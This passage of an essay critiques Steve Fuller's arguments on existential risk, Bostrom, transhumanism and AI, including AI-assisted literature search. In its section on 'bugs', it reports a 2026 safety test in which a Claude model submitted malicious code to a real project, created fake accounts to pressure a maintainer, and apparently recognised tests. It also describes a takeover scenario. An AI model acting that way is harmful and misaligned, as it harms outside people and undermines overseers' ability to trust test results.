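The advantage of backwardness applies only to the middle column, because only survivors can benefit from it. Even they might not recover. If the disaster that kills half of humanity has a 1 per cent chance of permanently preventing recovery, it adds another 0.1 per cent of existential risk, as much as the extinction scenario. Bostrom's definition covers this case because it includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

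Bostrom and Kahn disagree less about recovery than Fuller suggests. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom says one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, and that anyone who predicts otherwise has to explain why. If Kahn's plans made rebuilding more likely, they would reduce existential risk by Bostrom's definition.

### Does Bostrom start from small probabilities?

Fuller's comparison with Pascal assumes that existential disasters are very unlikely, but Bostrom doesn't think they are. In 2002 he wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability below 25 per cent. In 2013 he called estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century fairly typical, though he said that they rely heavily on subjective judgement. On AI, Agar and Vilaca (2025) quote his description of existential catastrophe as "a plausible default outcome" in *Superintelligence* (2014).

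The case for preventing risks this large doesn't depend on an astronomical number of future people. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, which justifies prevention on the same ordinary safety grounds as fire regulations.

Fuller's comparison works better against another part of the 2013 paper, where Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The value of so small a reduction comes entirely from the huge stakes, as in Pascal's wager. In a footnote, Bostrom acknowledges unresolved problems with reasoning about extremely small chances.

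Fuller could have challenged the estimates of extinction risk instead. Bostrom, for example, cites an informal poll, mainly of academic experts, whose median estimate was a 19 per cent chance of human extinction this century. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. But weak evidence for the 19 per cent estimate would not show that the risk is negligible.

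### Is Bostrom a bad transhumanist?

Fuller is right that Bostrom's definition describes only bad outcomes, but Bostrom's wider position is much closer to his own. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster. In 2003 he wrote that a superintelligence could help to eliminate disease and poverty, and that building one "with great care, as soon as possible" seemed to be the way to minimise overall risk. Fuller conceded in 2016 that Bostrom does not want to stop AI research, but worried that the idea of existential risk had led others to consider a halt and had given the precautionary principle "a new lease on life".

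Bostrom's 2002 paper contains a better example for Fuller's purposes, though Fuller doesn't discuss it. Bostrom argues that if a country refused to regulate a technology that could destroy the biosphere, other states might have to attack that country before it had used any violence. This is precaution backed by military force, and a government could abuse the argument by exaggerating a threat.

Fuller misreads Bostrom on cyborgs. He says Bostrom refuses to consider that a human being need not have the body of *Homo sapiens*. But two years earlier, Bostrom had defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, arguing that membership of a biological species may not be what we have reason to value. He added that permanently preventing humans from transforming themselves might itself be an existential catastrophe. Schuster and Woods make the opposite criticism in *The Existential Roots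 of Existential Risk*, objecting that Bostrom treats remaining merely human as a failure.

Merging with machines wouldn't remove the danger either. In one of Bostrom's scenarios from 2002, a human mind copied into a computer makes itself more and more intelligent, takes control of the world and prevents anyone else from following. This being could well be human by Fuller's standards, but everyone else would still have lost their future to it.

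Fuller gives too little attention to his point about adaptive preferences. Bostrom has a similar worry about a "false utopia", a world that seems desirable to us now but has irreversibly lost something people need to flourish. Fuller adds that people tend to want whatever world they expect, so those living in a false utopia might never complain. But he then says that success in the face of such a risk depends largely on whether people, perhaps in the next generation, come to see the changes as positive. If people adapt this way, they will probably approve of almost any change they live through, and the danger Fuller describes would count as success by his measure.

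### The Cold War as evidence

Fuller's confidence in Kahn rests on the Cold War, which he says "succeeded on its own terms" because none of the worst scenarios came true. But nobody had to rebuild after a nuclear attack, so that outcome can't show that Kahn's preparations would have worked. It also doesn't show that preparing for nuclear war was wiser than trying to prevent it. Peace may have lasted because of deterrence, diplomacy or luck, and the new technologies would have been little comfort if it had failed.

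The argument also has a selection problem. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to draw lessons from it, so people who look back will always find that humanity survived. Bostrom makes this point about the whole history of life on Earth and concludes that past survival is no reason to expect future survival. The point has less force against Fuller's preferred scenario, because a war that killed half of humanity would leave many people able to study it. The absence of such a war is some evidence that the risk was not overwhelming, but if the chance of war had been one in five, there would still have been peace four times out of five.

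### People who did not agree to the risk

Fuller returned to these themes in *Nietzschean Meditations* (2019), where he reads Nietzsche's announcement that God is dead as a call for humans to become godlike through their own efforts. The book appeared shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Meditations on a Theme*, Hewitt (2020) thought the virus highlighted many of the book's concerns.

In *Blank and Pitiless*, the philosopher Robert Frodeman (2020) calls Fuller the leading philosopher of transhumanism but accuses him of ignoring how the scale of technology has changed. Fuller's defence of risk relies on the past, when people took risks and dealt with the consequences afterwards. Frodeman says that since the atom bomb, technology has been able to destroy humanity, and that some losses would outweigh any later benefit. This is a strong objection to learning by trial and error, because humanity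 can't learn from an error that kills everyone.

Frodeman illustrates the argument with "gray goo", tiny self-replicating machines that consume everything alive. The example is weaker than the argument itself. In 2002, Bostrom thought responsible engineers had many ways to prevent such an accident, and he worried more about deliberate misuse.

Frodeman's other complaint is about consent. Fuller holds that the industrial revolution was worth the harm it did, but Frodeman doubts that the workers who died in the mills "would have agreed to their martyrdom" for the pleasure of later generations. Fuller had conceded something close to this in 2015, when he wrote that later generations come to approve of great changes, but that people who do not survive a transition, or who formed their values before it, would not necessarily agree.

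He draws no practical conclusion from this admission, although it undermines his measure of success. Later generations can say whether they are glad to live in an industrial society, but they can't answer for the people who died building it. A defender of Fuller could reply that precaution also imposes losses on people who never agreed to them, such as patients who die waiting for a new drug. That is true, so consent can't be the test in every case. But nobody can opt out of an experiment that puts the whole species at risk, the way a volunteer can refuse to board one of Fuller's research ships.

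Frodeman further argues that caring for one another depends on our being limited and mortal, so a successful transhumanism would also end humanity. He considers this objection decisive, but it is less persuasive, because people who did not age could still be injured, lonely or afraid, and would still need one another.

### A "growing trade"

Fuller says little about the organisations that study existential risk. In a 2015 essay he observed that the subject now had institutes on both sides of the Atlantic, and in a 2016 essay he referred to "a growing trade in the management of 'existential risks'". He does not examine any particular institute, its research or its funding in either essay.

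The field grew after 2002, when Bostrom complained that there was more scholarly work on the dung fly than on existential risks. By 2017, when Undark published *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, Cambridge had a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had done much of the work to secure $13 million for a new centre on the future of intelligence. The article defends the field, arguing that fears about superintelligence had probably also brought money and attention to the problems of existing AI.

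The word "trade" suggests that researchers benefit from keeping people worried. They may, but companies and scientists may also benefit when people aren't worried, and a motive doesn't show that a conclusion is false. *Democratising Risk* makes the more specific criticism that the most popular definitions of existential risk are still Bostrom's and assume a techno-utopian view of the future. In these essays, Fuller doesn't examine whether funding and a shared definition have narrowed the field's research, which is a question for social epistemology.

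## What Fuller says about artificial intelligence

When Fuller criticised Bostrom in 2015 and 2016, they were arguing about machines that did not exist. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Fuller had a real system to judge, and he did so in a short section of Peters, Jackson and colleagues' *AI and the future of humanity* (2023), a paper by sixteen writers. By late 2025 he was more interested in AI as a way of searching the academic literature.

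### Intelligence as a set of repertoires

In early 2023 a former student who ran a voicebot company interviewed ChatGPT as it imitated Fuller, then asked the real Fuller to assess the result. Fuller said he would have given it a high mark as student work, though not one for genius. If it had been presented as a real interview, he would have taken the answers for his own, given on autopilot. He concluded that ChatGPT could deliver "somewhat above average human performance".

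Fuller thinks we recognise intelligence in each other through repertoires, meaning patterned ways of talking, arguing and solving problems, and a machine can copy and extend a pattern. Because people developed these repertoires long before they knew what the brain had to do with them, he thinks our idea of intelligence never depended on what a thinker is made of. He calls favouring carbon-based over silicon-based beings "substrate bias" and lists it alongside biases of class, race and gender. He credits the computing pioneer Alan Turing with suspecting that this bias exists.

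Fuller suggests that the bias may be found mainly among academics. He points out that ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, worked adequately as a mental health counsellor, and that elderly people have become attached to robot carers. But ELIZA mostly turned its users' statements back into questions, and its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. Since people trusted such a crude program, their trust is poor evidence that a machine is intelligent.

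Fuller also asks why it should matter morally whether people know they are dealing with a machine. He later holds human designers responsible for the harm AI does, which suggests an answer. Someone who gets dangerous advice needs to know whether to complain about a counsellor or a software company, and can want to know this without being prejudiced against machines.

Fuller compares ChatGPT with a child learning to talk. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner that children become fluent with little reliable feedback, so they must have a large innate capacity. Fuller cites a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that ChatGPT also gains a great deal from minimal feedback. The comparison leaves out the earlier stage of training, in which a language model processes far more text than any child could hear. Fuller does mention a related difference in energy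 use, calling the computers' needs ecologically unsustainable at scale compared with those of human brains.

### Novel combinations

Fuller says that even original work is typically a new combination of things people could already conceive. The most radical combinations set a standard that others imitate and extend, as Newton's *Principia* did. Most human work is far less radical, so he thinks machines can match much of it.

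AI has since far exceeded Fuller's rating of "somewhat above average". On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). The problem concerns operators, which are rules for transforming the vectors in a space. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that has none, and a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers.

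Fuller could call this a novel combination, since every proof combines accepted assumptions by accepted rules. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built counterexamples in more general spaces by the 1980s, so the idea of a counterexample was conceivable. But mathematicians then spent decades without finding one for Hilbert space. The difficulty lies in finding the one combination that works among a vast number that don't. If "novel combination" covers both this result and a competent student essay, it doesn't explain the difference between them.

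Another result fits his account better. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Fuller says radical originality works this way, except that here a machine set the standard and people extended it. Both results support his refusal to reserve high intelligence for carbon-based beings, because a proof is valid or invalid regardless of who or what produced it.

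### Raising the human game

In 2023, Fuller advised humans to "abandon their substrate bias and raise their game". He expected AI to take over routine work in fields that require more than one university degree, including law, medicine and academia. Specialised systems could do this one field at a time, without artificial general intelligence. For him the only question was whether anyone would manage the transition or let it happen abruptly. He doesn't say who should manage it, though his proactionary welfare state is an obvious candidate.

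Fuller's advice that people raise their game assumes that they can outperform the machines. A good mathematician could reasonably believe that in 2023, but it is harder to believe after the results of late 2026. People can still choose which problems matter and try to understand the answers, but Fuller does not say whether that would count as raising their game.

The advice is also harsher than it first appears, because Fuller treats humanity as a status that people earn. In 2023 he wrote that our everyday sense of it "boils down to repertoire competence". A lawyer whose repertoire a machine can reproduce would then risk losing part of her claim to be human as well as her income. Someone who thinks people matter regardless of their abilities can accept everything Fuller says about silicon without accepting that conclusion.

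He sees another complication in intellectual property. His example is an endless artificial conversation between the philosopher Slavoj Žižek and the film director Werner Herzog, made up of things they have said in other contexts. Fuller says Žižek is easy to imitate because he has left a massive digital trail and draws on a finite range of sources. If Žižek sued, Fuller argues, he would be protecting his brand and not his humanity. That conclusion seems hasty, since people with no brand to protect also object when someone puts words in their mouths.

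### Three reasons to doubt a catastrophe

Fuller accepts that AI could threaten the species if it became so well integrated into human life that anything it did, deliberately or not, had effects everywhere. He doubts the threat will reach that scale, partly because the AI market is fairly varied, except possibly in China.

Variety helps if a disaster requires every system to fail at once. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic failure. The chance that all ten fail is practically zero. But if a single failure is enough, the chance of disaster is about 9.6 per cent, and each additional developer increases it. Fuller's worry about integration is closer to the case where everything fails together, while Bostrom's paperclip disaster would take only one developer's mistake. The failures might not be independent, because rival companies use similar methods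 and train their models on much of the same text.

He also distinguishes the damage that AI could do at scale from how intelligent it actually is. The distinction is sound, since a failing electricity grid can kill people without being intelligent. It is a reason to be careful with the word "superintelligence", but it doesn't make the damage less likely.

His remaining reason concerns blame. Designers may fail to anticipate "bugs" in how a system processes external information, and the machine may then make decisions that harm people. Fuller says such human error gives us no reason to call the machine a genius, "even in the event of a major AI-driven global catastrophe". He thus concedes that a catastrophe need not involve superintelligence. He argues about who would be responsible for such a catastrophe, but not about how likely it is.

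"Bugs" also describes some recent behaviour poorly. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall, although it should have fallen if the problem had been a mistake about the target. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

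The incident does support Fuller on responsibility, because people had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. Newer Claude models attacked less often, so developers may be able to reduce such attacks. But those models also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside tests.

Fuller's hopes for AI are hard to reconcile with placing all the responsibility on designers. He suggests that AIs may outgrow our biases, as children learn from their parents without repeating their mistakes. He also takes up another of Altman's ideas, imagining humans and AIs working together to decipher alien forms of intelligence. But we hold parents much less responsible for a grown child than for a small one. Similarly, the more an AI outgrows its makers, the less Fuller can attribute its behavior to their failure to anticipate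 a bug.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

Fuller's book *Media and the Power of Knowledge* (2026) is about who controls the means of communication. In *Truth is dead, and that's a good thing*, Fuller explains that for most of history media worked on a broadcast model, in which a few people produced information and everyone else consumed it. Literacy campaigns, for instance, generally emphasized teaching people to read more than to write for themselves. He thinks social media has disrupted this model by letting almost anyone become an authority, at least briefly.

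The book adapts the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's distinction between hot and cool media. For Fuller, a hot medium requires the audience to complete the message, as a prophet does, while a cool one invites them to conform to it, as a priest does. This almost reverses McLuhan's definition, in which hot media leave the audience little to fill in. In the Futures Podcast episode *Thinking Through the Machine w/ Prof. Steve Fuller*, recorded in November 2025, Fuller said that the internet began as a hot medium and cooled as smartphones made it easy to use.

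Fuller told the podcast's host that AI can surprise us partly because it works on our own writings, which we have never read or understood properly. Academics crowd around the research frontier because the jobs, funding and readers are there. AI has no career to protect, so in principle it could search everything they have published and find possible answers that nobody has explored. Fuller calls this material undiscovered public knowledge, a term from the information scientist Don Swanson.

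Swanson's best-known example, published in 1986, connected two sets of medical papers:

1. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold, reported that patients often had thick blood and platelets that clumped easily.
2. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous, reduced the clumping of platelets and affected how blood vessels react.
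3. Together these findings suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, but nobody had published that suggestion.

In a 32-patient trial published in 1989, Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah compared fish oil with olive oil. Fish oil delayed attacks during exposure to cold in patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no known underlying disease, but not in patients whose Raynaud's came with another illness. Swanson had found a good hypothesis through library research, but a trial was needed to show which patients it applied to.

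Fuller says that about 80 per cent of academic publications go more or less uncited or unread. For citations, this is roughly right in the humanities but far too high in medicine. In *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (2009), Vincent Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault found that about 82 per cent of humanities articles had no citations after five years, compared with 32 per cent in the social sciences, 27 per cent in the natural sciences and 12 per cent in medicine. Richard Van Noorden reported in *The science that's never been cited* (2017) that about 21 per cent of the 39 million papers from 1900 to 2015 in one large database had no citations. The database leaves out many books and smaller journals, so the figure for all academic publications is probably higher. An uncited paper may still have had many readers.

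Fuller's argument doesn't depend on the 80 per cent figure. In Swanson's example, specialists knew each set of papers, but neither group had a reason to read the other's. Undiscovered knowledge of this kind could exist even in a literature where every paper had a hundred citations.

His claim that AI lacks academics' biases is more doubtful. For *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Andres Algaba and colleagues removed references from computer science papers and asked language models to suggest the missing ones. They report that the models favoured highly cited work even more strongly than the human authors had. Developers have since replaced those models, so the study can't show how strong the bias is now. But it does show that a system without career ambitions can pick up academics' citation habits, probably because famous papers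 appear so often in its training text. A researcher can counter this by telling an AI to look, much as Swanson did, for related papers that never cite each other.

That requires a researcher who knows what to ask for. In *Navigating Post-Truth*, a podcast interview with Fuller, Lawrence pairs AI's potential to generate new knowledge with the importance of asking better questions. In the terms of Fuller's book, someone uses AI as a hot medium when they treat its answer as a hypothesis to test, and as a cool medium when they simply accept it.

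Fuller had argued earlier that media outside academia's control would change the terms on which academics can charge rent for knowledge. AI may well weaken academics' position further, but if a few companies own the best tools for searching the literature, those companies can charge the rent instead.

### Invented quotations

An AI that searches the literature also has to report accurately what it finds. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says that after five rounds of editing he found 26 quotations in his book that didn't hold up, some of them invented by AI. He then turned to Fuller for a column. According to MediaPost's *Steve Fuller And The Trouble With Truth* (2026), Fuller said that AI's mixing and matching of quotations "might end up producing something that effectively is the truth".

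This may be true of ideas. A machine could combine sentences from several thinkers into a correct claim that none of them made. But a quotation is also evidence that a particular person said something, and an invented one is false evidence even if it sounds wise. Swanson's method depends on its sources being real. If an AI had invented one of the papers on fish oil, the link to Raynaud's syndrome would have lost part of its support.

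Fuller's tolerance here fits his wider view of truth. In *We don't have different perspective, we inhabit different realities*, he names generative AI, alongside neuroscience and quantum mechanics, as a development that will strengthen critics of the belief that everyone shares one reality. However, a reader who wants to check a quotation has to assume that they and the author share at least one archive.

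### Pauses, regulation and a developer that waits

Fuller does not appear to have taken a public position on pausing AI development, on AI regulation or on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. In a postscript to the 2023 paper, Michael Peters discusses the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but Fuller's section does not mention it. The subject did not come up in the podcast of November 2025 either. Fuller has debated Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, but the Lifeboat Foundation's *AI and the mysteries of reality* (2026) advertises their debate as being about whether AI can make genuine scientific discoveries.

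His scheme can still be applied to a case he hasn't discussed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial large-scale training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Holding back before anyone has shown harm looks precautionary, or down-wing, while building ever more capable machines looks up-wing.

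On balance, the company is closer to the proactionary pole, because the side constraint Fuller allowed in the Breakthrough Institute interview could cover a short delay. A supporter of precaution is unlikely to see the delay as a victory, because forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

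The case fits Fuller's procedure less well. He expects people who want restraint to justify it against people who want to innovate. Here one company proposed the innovation, imposed the restraint and decided how long it should last, while the people who would bear the risk had no part in the decision.
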